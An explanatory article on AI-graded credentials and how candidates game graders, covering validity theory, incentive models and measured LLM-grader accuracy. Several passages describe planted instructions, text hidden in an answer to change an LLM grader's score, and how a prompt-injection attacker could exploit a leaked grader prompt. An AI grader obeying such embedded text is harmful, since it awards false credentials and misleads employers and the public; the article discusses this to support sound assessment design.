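# AI-Graded Credentials and Candidates Who Optimize Against the Grader

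## What AI-graded credentials are and how candidates adapt to the grader

An AI-graded credential is a certificate, badge or test score meant to show that someone has a skill, and based wholly or partly on a score from software. Universities, employers and immigration offices use these credentials to choose among people they have never met. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that runs the GRE admission test, has used its essay-scoring program e-rater since 1999. More recently, candidates have gained access to capable language models, which they can use to prepare their answers or write them.

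A hypothetical candidate uses real tools to prepare for the essay in the GRE General Test, which graduate schools use in admissions. She writes a practice essay, gives it to a chatbot with the scoring guide that ETS publishes, and asks for a stronger version. She submits that version to ETS's *ScoreItNow!™ Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE® General Test*, which returns an immediate score from e-rater, and she keeps revising until the score stops rising. On test day she has 30 minutes, no chatbot, and a word processor with no spelling checker, according to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025). E-rater also contributes to her official score.

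A high score could mean that weeks of comparing her drafts with the chatbot's taught her to build an argument. It could also mean that she only learned which habits raise e-rater's scores, or that she memorized two polished paragraphs before the test. ETS also lets graduate schools read the essay, but the essay doesn't show how she came to write it.

### How a grader turns an answer into a score

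A grader is anything that turns an answer into a score, and AI graders come in two main kinds. The older kind, the feature-based grader, measures features of a text and combines the measurements with a fixed formula. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version of e-rater that uses ten features.

Four of the ten are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) and style. The program counts the errors of each type, adds one, divides by the number of words in the essay and takes the logarithm. Adding one keeps the logarithm defined when an essay has no errors, but it also gives the longer of two flawless essays a better rate. Two features measure structure. One compares the essay with a five-paragraph plan (an introduction, three main points with support for each, a conclusion) and lowers the value for anything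 missing, while a fourth main point adds nothing. The other is the average length of those parts. Two more measure how common the essay's words are in English and how many letters they have. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays at each score level.

Then comes the arithmetic. For each feature the program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which puts all ten in the same units (z₁ to z₁₀). It multiplies each by a weight (w₁ to w₁₀), adds the results and stretches the sum onto the scoring scale:

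score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

The weights come from a statistical fit to human scores or from expert judgement, and the constants a and b make the average and spread of the scores match a human grader's. In the school and admission tests that Attali and Burstein analysed, structure had the most weight, and the two vocabulary comparisons together had about 15%. In 2020, ETS listed further features, including sentence variety and idiomatic word combinations.

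This formula does not check whether a claim is true or whether a reason supports its conclusion. Its features stand in for those things tolerably well as long as people who write grammatical, well-organized paragraphs also tend to reason well. Jiangang Hao, a research director at ETS, argues that generative AI weakens that link, and *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) reports that e-rater scores machine-written GRE essays higher than human graders do.

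The newer kind, the LLM grader, uses a large language model, the type of system that runs chatbots, to score answers against a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria). The operator writes a prompt containing the question, the rubric and perhaps a few human-scored sample answers. Software adds the candidate's answer and a request for a score. The model continues this text one word fragment at a time, choosing each fragment using probabilities learned in training. Its output includes a number, often with a few sentences of reasons, and a short script extracts the number. Because the choice of fragments can involve chance, the same answer may get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next, so some operators average several runs or adjust the results to match human scores.

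When a language model does the grading, nobody writes down features or weights. The advantage is that the model can respond to whether an example supports a claim, which e-rater's ten measurements cannot detect. But the operator cannot see what changed a score, and the model's stated reasons are also generated text, which may not match whatever produced the score. The candidate's answer is part of the same text as the operator's instructions, so the model can treat a sentence in the answer as an instruction.

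### Three present-day examples

The Pearson Test of English (PTE) Academic is a computer-based test whose scores, from 10 to 90, count towards university admission and towards visas for Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Human experts score sample answers to every speaking and writing question, and Pearson trains its scoring engines to reproduce those judgements, according to the *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*. The engine for writing, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, uses statistics from large bodies of text to estimate how close words and passages are in meaning. This technique predates LLM graders by decades.

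Software scores every type of question on Pearson's PTE Academic test. For seven types, including the essay, a human expert also reviews the content before the score becomes final. When a candidate describes an image aloud, software and a human both score the content and a second human settles any disagreement, while software alone scores pronunciation and fluency. An answer that scores zero for content gets no points for anything else. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, the essay makes up about 7% of the overall score but 31% of the writing score. Candidates can ask for a rescore, in which two human graders judge every extended answer afresh and a third decides where they differ. The rescore replaces the original result, whether it is higher or lower. Pearson keeps its scoring models private.

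The role of software in the GRE essay is less clear. According to ETS's *Interpreting Your GRE® Scores* for 2026–27, graders rate the essay's overall quality on a 6-point scale, a process "including receiving a score from" e-rater. The guide gives no rule for combining that score with a human one. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe an older "check score" arrangement, in which the human score stands unless e-rater's differs from it. If it does, a second human reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. ETS has since cut the essay section from two tasks to one, and its current description does not confirm that it still uses the 2014 rule. Trained analysts, using software that detects similarity between essays, and experienced content experts still review every essay, according to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*.

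OpenAI issues several awards that look alike on a CV. Its free Academy courses lead to badges. Each assessment has 10 to 20 questions drawn at random from a bank of 50, and candidates need 80% to pass. Those who fail can try again with a new selection. OpenAI doesn't mention using a model to grade the answers, and it says that neither the badges nor the certificates for finishing a series of courses are certifications.

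The certifications are a separate programme. In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched AI Foundations, a course inside ChatGPT that led to a certification of "job-ready AI skills". Further courses and a hands-on project led to a fuller OpenAI Certification. ETS, the course company Coursera and Pearson's badge service Credly were to help maintain the standard. A free Academy course now has the same name but earns only a badge, so an employer who sees "AI Foundations" on an application should check which course the applicant took.

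OpenAI has not said whether a model sets any of the scores in OpenAI Certified, its invite-only app where business and education customers take assessments and earn credentials. For some assessments, such as role-plays, OpenAI states that the app may return a score and an "AI-generated feedback summary", but it describes only the summary as AI-generated. A model probably sets the score too, since one that can summarise a role-play could also score it.

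Certification bodies in other trades have adopted AI more slowly. *Measuring What Matters*, from the American National Standards Institute, describes organisations that leave final decisions to people and use AI mostly for repeatable, low-stakes tasks.

### Construct, validity, reliability and gaming

Test researchers have a vocabulary for what can go wrong with a score, and four of its terms matter here.

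The construct is the skill or knowledge that an assessment is meant to measure. For the GRE essay, ETS defines it as critical thinking and analytical writing: expressing complex ideas clearly, supporting them with reasons and examples, staying on the point, and controlling standard written English. The construct excludes knowledge of particular subjects, so if the question is about city planning, a candidate should get no credit just for knowing facts about it.

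Validity is how far the evidence supports a particular use of a score. Attali and Burstein give an example of a score that lacks it. A grader that looked only at essay length would agree with human graders almost as well as human graders agree with one another, because people who write well tend to write more, at least under a time limit. No one would accept its scores as proof of good writing. The same score can therefore be valid for one purpose and poor for another. ETS recommends GRE scores as evidence of readiness for graduate study, but warns that they are not the best guide to how long a student will take to finish.

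Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with another question, another grader or another day. A grader that counts words is perfectly consistent on any one essay, so consistency does not establish validity. ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement* gives the GRE figures on a scale from zero to one: 0.94 for the mathematics section, 0.88 for the verbal section and 0.77 for the essay. Disagreement between graders does not explain the lower essay figure, since the two ratings of an essay agree about 97% of the time. ETS calculates the essay's reliability from people who took the test more than once, and their scores change with the question and the day (some of them had presumably also improved in between). The essay's standard error is 0.40 points, so someone whose true level is 4 will usually score 3.5, 4 or 4.5. Near a cut-off, that is enough to turn a pass into a fail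 even when no one has tried to trick the grader.

Gaming means raising the score by methods that do not improve the skill being tested. Test researchers call these methods construct-irrelevant response strategies. A candidate facing the word-counting grader would use padding. This is an old concern in the field. Attali and Burstein include among the standard objections to automated scoring that the software may work only when everyone writes in good faith.

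### Six ways to raise a score

The simplest way for candidates to adapt is to learn the skill, which is legitimate with or without a chatbot. OpenAI built its certification course on this idea, with ChatGPT as tutor, practice space and source of feedback. Candidates' scores then rise with their skill, so the credential works as intended.

Fitting the style that the grader rewards is harder to judge. Sometimes it only means following the rules. Pearson publishes the fact that an essay needs 200 to 300 words for full marks on form, so a candidate who writes 250 is meeting a stated requirement. The 2006 version of e-rater also gave credit for longer words, which no teacher would list as a goal in itself. A candidate who swaps short words for long ones to raise the score breaks no rule, but has not become a better writer. People disagree about whether to call this gaming. Some defend it because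 the test-maker chose the formula and must accept the results. Others object that a university assumes the score reflects the skill the test is meant to measure, and has no way of knowing that long words raised it.

Practicing against software that resembles the real grader is legal and legitimate, and some test makers offer it themselves. ETS has offered ScoreItNow!, and Pearson has a Scored Practice Test. Other companies supply imitations. PrepEx's *PTE Academic score guide* labels its own practice scores as estimates because Pearson does not publish its full algorithm. A chatbot given the public rubric is a cheaper substitute, but its accuracy is unknown. It is disputed whether higher scores from this practice reflect better writing. People learn to write through feedback, but repeated revision against one grader keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not it reflects skill. A candidate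 whose writing has improved should also do better on a new question scored by a reader who does not share the grader's scoring tendencies.

A template is a memorised text with gaps that the candidate fills to suit the question. Schools teach essay outlines, and using one is generally accepted. Templates become a problem when most of the answer is memorised. Pearson gives no points to an answer that fails to deal properly with the question because of "significant amounts" of memorised material, though deciding what counts as significant takes a good deal of judgement. ETS may cancel a GRE score when an essay is unusually similar to other candidates' essays or appears to borrow from elsewhere. The invented candidate broke no test-day rule by practising with a chatbot, but she would risk losing her score if she reproduced its paragraphs from memory.

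Planted instructions are text inside an answer that addresses an LLM grader and aims to change its score. Using them is clearly cheating, and they show no skill that a credential could certify, unless the subject is computer security. They are also specific to LLM graders. E-rater's formula would measure such a sentence like any other text, and a human grader who noticed it would immediately recognize its purpose.

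Having a model write the answer during a test is cheating when the test is meant to measure unaided work. The GRE bans aids of any kind and any attempt to give or receive help, and it requires an original essay. Candidates who take it at home on their own computers must turn off Grammarly and spelling checkers before they start. A credential in working with AI, such as OpenAI's, has to let candidates use a model because using one is the skill being tested. Its issuer has to state which parts of the work candidates must do alone, since they cannot infer that from older exams.

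## Stating what a pass should prove and what the grader should reward

Whether a trick counts as gaming depends on what the certificate is meant to prove. Swapping short words for long ones is worthless as evidence of reasoning, but it would be legitimate in a vocabulary test. So whoever runs an AI-graded credential has to write down what a pass should prove before testing the grader. Credentials differ considerably in what they are meant to prove. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (2026) contrasts a licence, which people must usually hold before they may practise an occupation, with certification, which is normally voluntary and traditionally shows competence to enter an advanced level of practice. In business and industry, a certification may show only that someone has mastered a particular product, such as a piece of software or a medical device, and an employer could easily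 mistake it for proof of professional competence.

An invented certificate for people who answer complaints at insurance companies will serve as an example. A pass should mean that the holder can read a claim file and the policy, work out whether the company should pay, and explain the decision to the customer. The exam consists of two letters explaining such decisions. An LLM grader marks each letter out of 100 for content (the right decision for the right reasons) and out of 100 for style (clear, courteous, well-organized prose). Candidates need a weighted average of at least 70 to earn the certificate.

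### From a letter to a certificate

Test researchers once had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence about a test but much less on which evidence a particular test needs. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Michael Kane (1990) proposed that people start from what they want a score to mean, spell out each step of reasoning from the candidate's answer to the final decision, and then look for evidence that each step holds. The claim that a candidate can handle complaints needs much more support than the claim that she wrote two good letters.

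There are four steps, and *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* labels them scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

Scoring turns each letter into a number. It assumes that a letter gets 80 because it has the qualities the rubric describes. That assumption fails if a candidate hides an instruction to the grader in her letter, because the mark no longer depends on those qualities. It also fails, less obviously, when the grader overrates a habit, such as by giving content marks for a sympathetic opening paragraph.

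Generalisation is the inference from these two letters to the letters the candidate would write about other, similar files. Reliability figures, such as the GRE essay's 0.77, are evidence for this step. Jonathan Sherbino, writing for medical teachers, suggests asking whether the scores can be replicated and where the measurement error comes from. Memorized answers break this inference. Suppose a candidate has memorized a fine refusal letter about storm damage, and the exam asks for one. The grader may score that letter correctly, but the candidate would not get the same score for a letter about a stolen bicycle.

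Extrapolation is the step from exam letters to letters at work. Here Sherbino asks whether scores predict performance in the real world and whether the artificial setting affects them. Suppose a candidate learns through repeated practice that the grader rewards three reasons for every decision. She gives three reasons in every exam letter, and her scores are very consistent. At work, when a customer's claim fails for one good reason, she gives that reason and two bad ones.

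If complaint handlers at the company write their own letters, a letter that a chatbot wrote during the exam also breaks the extrapolation from the exam to the job. If the company gives them the same chatbot, the useful skill is noticing when it has misread the policy, and the exam ought to test that.

The last step, which Kane's framework calls implications, goes from expected performance at work to the decision to certify, and it needs a pass mark that the issuer can defend. Gaming can spoil this step even when every mark follows the rubric. If an easy trick raises most scores by ten points, a pass mark of 70 that used to admit only competent handlers now admits some who are not competent. *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* warns that false passes in the health professions can end with poorly qualified practitioners treating patients. In complaint handling, customers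 would lose money owed to them under their policies.

Kane considers an interpretation invalid if it rests on doubtful assumptions, so one bad step is enough to invalidate the whole argument. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* recommends gathering evidence for all four steps and working hardest on the weakest. For an AI-graded credential, the step that needs the most work may not be the one with the best statistics. High agreement between the AI grader and human graders supports the scoring step, but only for answers written in the same way as those in the comparison. It provides no evidence about memorized letters or the job.

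### Irrelevant ease, and what a test does to people

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, gives a broader account of what can go wrong. A test may leave out part of the construct, as the complaints exam would if every file in it called for a refusal. Scores may also differ between people for reasons outside the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance.

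Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard or too easy. Heavy reading in a science test lowers the marks of poor readers who know the science. Scores come out too high for candidates who already know the passage in a reading test, or who have practiced the piece a music examiner gives them to sight-read. The memorized storm letter is another case of this "construct-irrelevant easiness". Under Messick's definition, the irrelevant differences are also reliable, meaning they recur at the next sitting, so an issuer can't find them by checking that scores are consistent.

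Messick admitted that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers adopted as a goal. The style marks in the complaints exam raise the same problem. Style is irrelevant if the certificate certifies only that the holder decides claims correctly, but if it certifies that customers will understand the decision, clarity belongs in the score, though elegance probably doesn't. The issuer has to settle this when writing the certificate's claim.

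Messick also treated the consequences of testing, intended or not, as part of validity, but he did not think every bad consequence makes a test invalid. Suppose candidates who speak English as a second language pass less often. The test is flawed if the grader marks them down for phrasing that is unusual but clear. If their letters confuse customers, the low pass rate is a problem for social policy instead.

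How people prepare is also a consequence of a test. Burkhardt (2009) argues that the types of task in high-stakes school exams largely determine what happens in most classrooms, or "what you test is what you get". If training firms responded to the complaints certificate by drilling candidates in courteous openings and neglecting the policies, Messick would have counted that as evidence about the certificate.

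Not everyone accepts this. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that researchers have used the word "validity" for two incompatible concerns, whether evidence supports what a score means and whether it supports using the score in some way. *Reflections on a framework for validation* observes that Messick seemed to require every kind of evidence for every test, which becomes a monumental job once it includes unintended consequences. Shepard (2016) replies that people always design a test for some purpose, so the evidence should concern that purpose, and that Kane's approach keeps the work manageable by picking out the claims that most need checking, including those about consequences.

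The dispute over how broadly to define validity matters less for gaming than for most other topics. When candidates change how they prepare, a score of 70 no longer means the same thing, so even someone with Cizek's narrower idea of validity has a reason to look at preparation. The testing standards that the American Psychological Association publishes with two other bodies similarly treat the discovery of an unintended consequence as a reason to consider rival explanations of the scores.

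### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In a talk on assessment, Alison Wolf compared people with beams. A beam lies still while an engineer measures it, but people react to being measured, especially when the result affects their future. Two well-known laws concern this difference.

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that any regular statistical pattern is likely to collapse when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, where a steady relationship between the money supply and the rest of the economy had broken down soon after officials began to rely on it. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement* traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* was about audits of British universities.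 A grader that only counted words would have the same problem, since candidates would start to pad their answers.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, arrived at a law similar to Goodhart's in the 1970s. The more a society uses a number to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added to Goodhart that heavier use of the number also does more to distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, private contractors in Texarkana taught struggling pupils for fees that depended on the pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, which ruined the scores and turned lessons into rehearsal. Campbell still thought that achievement tests could be good indicators where teachers aim at general competence.

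Some evidence from schools supports Campbell's law. According to ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, dramatic gains on some American states' high-stakes tests did not appear to carry over to lower-stakes tests. ASCD, an association for educators, takes the law to mean that higher stakes make a measure less valid. That is a bit stronger than what Campbell wrote. He described a pressure to corrupt the measure, and how much harm it does depends on how easily people can raise the number without doing the thing it measures.

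Neither law gives a way to work out how easily that happens. Both also group together responses that an issuer would want to distinguish, since a candidate who studies harder because there's an exam is also responding to a measure.

### Which kind of effort a score rewards

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, built a model that does keep those responses apart. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan are computer scientists at Cornell University. Their candidate has a fixed amount of effort to spend and divides it among activities, some useful and some not. The issuer can't see the activities. It sees only features, such as a content mark and a style mark, and each activity raises one or more features at a certain rate. In symbols, the feature Fᵢ depends on the total

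α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ

where xⱼ is the effort spent on activity j and αⱼᵢ is the rate at which that activity raises the feature. Returns may diminish as the total grows. The issuer chooses a rule that turns the features into a score, and the candidate then divides her effort in whatever way makes the score highest. The issuer would like a rule for which the best division is also the desirable one, say all study and no cheating.

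The complaints exam gives a small example, with invented numbers and steady returns. Let C be the content mark, S the style mark and w the weight on style, so that the two weights add to 1:

score = (1 − w) × C + w × S

An hour of study adds 3 content points, and an hour of polishing adds 6 style points. If style has weight w in the score and content has weight 1 − w, an hour of study raises the score by 3(1 − w) and an hour of polishing raises it by 6w. Polishing therefore raises the score more when 6w > 3(1 − w), or w > 1/3.

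| Weight on style | Score gained per hour of study | Score gained per hour of polishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.33 (one third) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.40 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

An issuer might put 60% of the weight on content to make it the priority, but a candidate who calculates where extra effort earns the most points will work on polish instead.

Here the issuer can fix the problem by lowering w. Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of a school class shows when changing the weights works and when it can't. A teacher bases grades on a test and on homework, and a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the web. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Dishonesty is then the faster way to raise either score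 by itself. But if the two scores count equally, and each further hour adds as much as the first, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade because it raises both scores, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If the test counted for more than two thirds of the grade, cheating would again add more than studying.

If dishonesty becomes easier and earns 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of cheating adds 2 points to the test and 24 minutes of copying adds 2 points to the homework. In 48 minutes the student gains as much on each as an hour of study would give, with 12 minutes left to gain more, so no choice of weights can make studying the best plan.

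Their main result concerns that swap. If a candidate can replace the desired activity with others that raise every feature at least as much for less effort, no sensible rule will get her to do the desired activity. A sensible rule is, roughly, one under which better features never lower the score and some feature is always worth improving. If no such swap exists, some sensible rule will work, and a weighted sum is enough. Whether a swap exists depends only on the rates. The candidate's effort budget and the way returns diminish affect which weights the issuer should pick.

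So an LLM grader that responds to the same features as a formula won't discourage gaming any better, however subtle its judgement, because a weighted sum could already have produced the same incentive. An LLM grader helps when it picks up something the formula missed, such as whether the reason in the letter actually appears in the policy. But a chatbot that does the homework in a minute raises the return on effort spent copying so far that no weighting can compensate, and the issuer has to change the exam conditions instead.

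### When everyone's style is perfect

Suppose next that an AI tool gives every candidate full style marks for no effort, and that the complaints exam has a style weight of 0.4. Without the tool, a candidate with 50 for content and 70 for style scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58. She could reach 70 with five hours of polishing, which would raise her style mark to 100, or with six hours and forty minutes of study. With the tool, she scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70 and passes without preparing.

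Everyone now gets the same 40 points for style, so only content separates one score from another. More polishing adds nothing, because style marks stop at 100, while an hour of study still adds 1.8 points. But the incentive problem remains, because candidates can now pass with lower content marks. Someone with a style mark of 70 used to need 70 for content to pass. Now that their style mark is 100, they need only 50. Candidates with content marks between 50 and 70 have lost their reason to study, because they already pass.

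Scoring only content, and keeping the pass mark at 70, would hold all candidates to the same standard. Raising the pass mark to 82 instead would bring the content requirement back to 70 for people who use the tool, but a candidate who wrote her own letters and got a style mark of 70 would then need 90 for content. If the certificate is also meant to show that its holder writes well, the issuer has to see some writing done without the tool.

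Messick noticed a related gap in one of Kane's own examples, a placement test for algebra and calculus. The usual total score lets strength in some skills make up for weakness in others, and Kane had not examined whether it should. In the complaints exam, free marks for style make up for a poor grasp of insurance policies. Messick mentioned minimum requirements for each skill as an alternative, and a pass rule could include them.

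The Kleinberg and Raghavan model is also limited because it assumes that candidates always want a higher score, whereas most people taking a certificate just want to pass. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open what kind of rule works when the result is only pass or fail. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies that case, with candidates who put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability and who may not fully understand how the grader works.

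Other limits are harder to overcome. The 2018 model covers one candidate, or many identical ones, but real candidates differ. Someone whose style mark is already 95 has little to gain from polishing her prose, so the same weights may lead her to study the policy documents and another candidate to work on style. The model also assumes that candidates calculate perfectly and that the issuer knows how many points an hour of each activity adds. An issuer who wanted to use the model would have to measure those rates.

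### Whether to publish the rubric

Candidates can only respond to weights that they know or can guess, but Kleinberg and Raghavan don't regard keeping the weights secret as a robust defence. Information about the weights leaks out through the grading decisions, and in the meantime insiders have an advantage over everyone else. A training firm that has sent two hundred people through the complaints exam can compare their results and work out roughly what the grader rewards, while someone studying alone can't.

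Fairness is another argument for openness, and it fits Messick's scheme. A candidate who could have named the relevant policy clause, but didn't know the letter had to name it, loses marks for something other than lack of skill. Openness also helps people learn. Burkhardt notes that the tasks in high-stakes tests show teachers and students, in a form they readily understand, what kinds of performance will earn recognition.

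The case against publishing rubrics starts from the same observation, that what the exam displays clearly comes to dominate teaching and whatever it leaves out gets dropped. A published rubric also gives template writers an outline, and any candidate can paste it into a chatbot and ask for a letter that satisfies every line. Defenders of secrecy can concede that rubrics leak and still argue that a few months' delay is worthwhile. Burkhardt's evidence concerns types of task rather than written scoring criteria, so it doesn't settle the matter.

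The complaints exam suggests that the effect of publishing a rubric depends on what the rubric rewards, because candidates who see it will follow it more closely. A candidate who learns the weights will study if style counts for 0.2 of the score, but will polish her style instead if it counts for 0.4. "States the correct decision and the clause that supports it" is safe to publish because a candidate can meet it only by reading the policy and getting the answer right, whereas anyone can meet "Opens by acknowledging the customer's feelings" with a memorized line. The stronger case is therefore for publishing the criteria and the weights, and for treating any criterion that the issuer would rather hide as a fault in the rubric.

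That case does not cover everything the issuer holds. A candidate who sees the claim file a week early can have someone else work out the decision, so the files should stay secret until the exam. The exact wording of the LLM grader's prompt would do little to help a learner but could help someone write a planted instruction, so it makes sense to withhold that too. Since secrets leak, though, the grader has to be able to cope with an attacker who has read the prompt.

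## Checking the grader on honest answers

Before an issuer tries to fool its own grader, it needs to know how the grader scores honest answers. For the complaints exam, the issuer would collect a few hundred letters, have two trained people score each one independently, and compare their scores with the LLM grader's. It needs two people because human graders also disagree, and the natural standard for the model is how closely they agree with each other. That agreement varies a lot. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations between first and second markers of British psychology degree work that range from 0.47 to 0.93.

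### Measuring agreement

Suppose human graders give five answers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives them 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The model ranks the answers correctly but scores each one a point too high.

Exact agreement, the share of answers that get identical scores, is zero here. Adjacent agreement, the share within one point, is 100%. Correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, is 1 because adding a point to every score doesn't change the pattern. Average severity is the gap between the two averages. The model averages 4.4 and the humans 3.4, so the model is lenient by one point.

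Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual headline figure in essay scoring, compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. It squares each gap, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores for the same answer) ÷ (average squared gap over all possible pairings)

Every gap in the example is one point, so the top of the fraction is 1. Pairing each of the five human scores with each of the five model scores gives 25 pairs, whose squared gaps total 77 and average 3.08. Kappa is 1 − 1/3.08, or about 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) gives 0.70 as the level automated scoring needs for operational use, so this model falls just short.

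With a pass mark of 4, the humans pass two candidates and the model passes four. A second hypothetical model, which scores the answers 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, has almost the same kappa but a different fault.

| | Model that is always a point high | Model that bunches scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 60% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Average severity | 1 point lenient | 0 |
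| Passes at a mark of 4 (humans pass 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Passes at a mark of 5 (humans pass 1) | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting a point fully corrects the lenient model's scores, but no adjustment can fully correct the bunched model's, because it gives a 4 both to an answer worth 4 and to an answer worth 5. This is why Rangel and Davalos object to summarizing a grader with a single coefficient.

Exact agreement has a further weakness when most answers deserve the same result. If human graders pass 85% of honest candidates on the complaints exam, a grader that passes everybody agrees with them 85% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on chatbot answers and found a gap between exact agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, in all of them. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the reference verdict 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511.

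### How close current models come

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and three generations of Llama on essays by American schoolchildren and by university students learning English. The models had no special training, and none had a kappa above 0.34. The two human graders of the school essays reached 0.72 with each other.

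The newest proprietary models did better than models whose weights anyone can download. Rangel and Davalos gave 1,000 American school essays, scored from 1 to 6, to 18 of the downloadable models, and the best reached an agreement of 0.604 with human graders. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the same as the 0.745 between human graders on this type of essay. But the Claude models graded only 50 of the essays, and the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85, so an issuer would want to test several hundred answers before relying on such a figure. Newer models are also not always better graders. GLM-5.3 reached 0.50, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 reached 0.60.

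AI graders agree most with human graders where answers are easiest to check. On school mathematics answers marked from 0 to 4, *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave exactly the human score 83.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.951. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 53.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.808.

A model that agrees with human markers at one institution may not do so at another. Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Academic staff had already marked the assignments, and their marks counted towards degrees. The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, then tested the best version for each model on the rest. The highest kappa, measuring agreement with the staff marks, was 0.616 at Cambridge,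 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. The prompts that worked best for Claude and Gemini left out the rubric. A model that comes closest to the human marks without seeing the criteria may not be applying them, which should concern an issuer that has published a rubric.

### Short answers, long answers and the middle of the scale

LLM graders tend to avoid the ends of the scale. In Rangel and Davalos's test, 97% of the downloadable models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that humans had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans had scored 1.

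Length accounts for part of this. Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which models and humans disagreed most. The models overrated short, thin essays that were readable and stuck to the question, and marked down long, well-developed essays for small slips in spelling or punctuation that the human graders let pass. Rangel and Davalos found that the typical model scored the shortest fifth of their essays, those of 234 words or fewer, half a point too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

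Human graders may give longer essays higher scores because they contain fuller arguments or just because they are longer, so the human scores aren't necessarily right. In the complaints exam, a short letter that gives the right decision and cites the right clause may be the best one. If human graders mark it down, the issuer should retrain them before adjusting the model.

Some of the bunching may also be a statistical artifact. Human scores contain errors, so the essays with the highest human scores include some that were scored too high by chance, and another grader will tend to score those lower. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered study, checked for this by using one human grader to sort essays by quality and another to measure the models' error. The bunching remained on two of four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other.

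### Severity and halo

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen then scored 2,377 essays, three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. The rest were American school essays.

On the Brazilian essays, the models' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation gave little reason to choose one grader over another. But Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the human standard on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. On the American essays, the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained humans were about 1% apart.

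Differences of that size change who passes. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian candidates, judging by the human scores. Correcting its average score with 100 human-scored essays cut the wrongful fails to 10%, but 16% of candidates then wrongly passed. These percentages are rough because the human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave them. Still, Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models should make pass decisions alone, even after correction.

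A software update can also change the standard. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points, which would look like a sudden drop in candidates' ability. Rescoring 20 fixed essays after each update reliably detected four of the five version changes in the study, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays.

Halo is the tendency of one good impression to raise the marks on every criterion. In the complaints exam, elegant prose would raise the content mark as well as the style mark, giving style more influence than its official weight. Sunkavalli measured halo as how much a grader's marks for different criteria move together beyond what the essay's quality and each criterion's difficulty explain. The planned comparison, which set the models' marks on Brazilian essays against human marks on American ones, suggested that models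 might show more halo than trained humans. When Sunkavalli compared models and humans on the same American essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two humans. That check was not part of the registered plan, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. There is better evidence that asking for each criterion in a separate request reduces halo, as this roughly halved it in six cheaper models.

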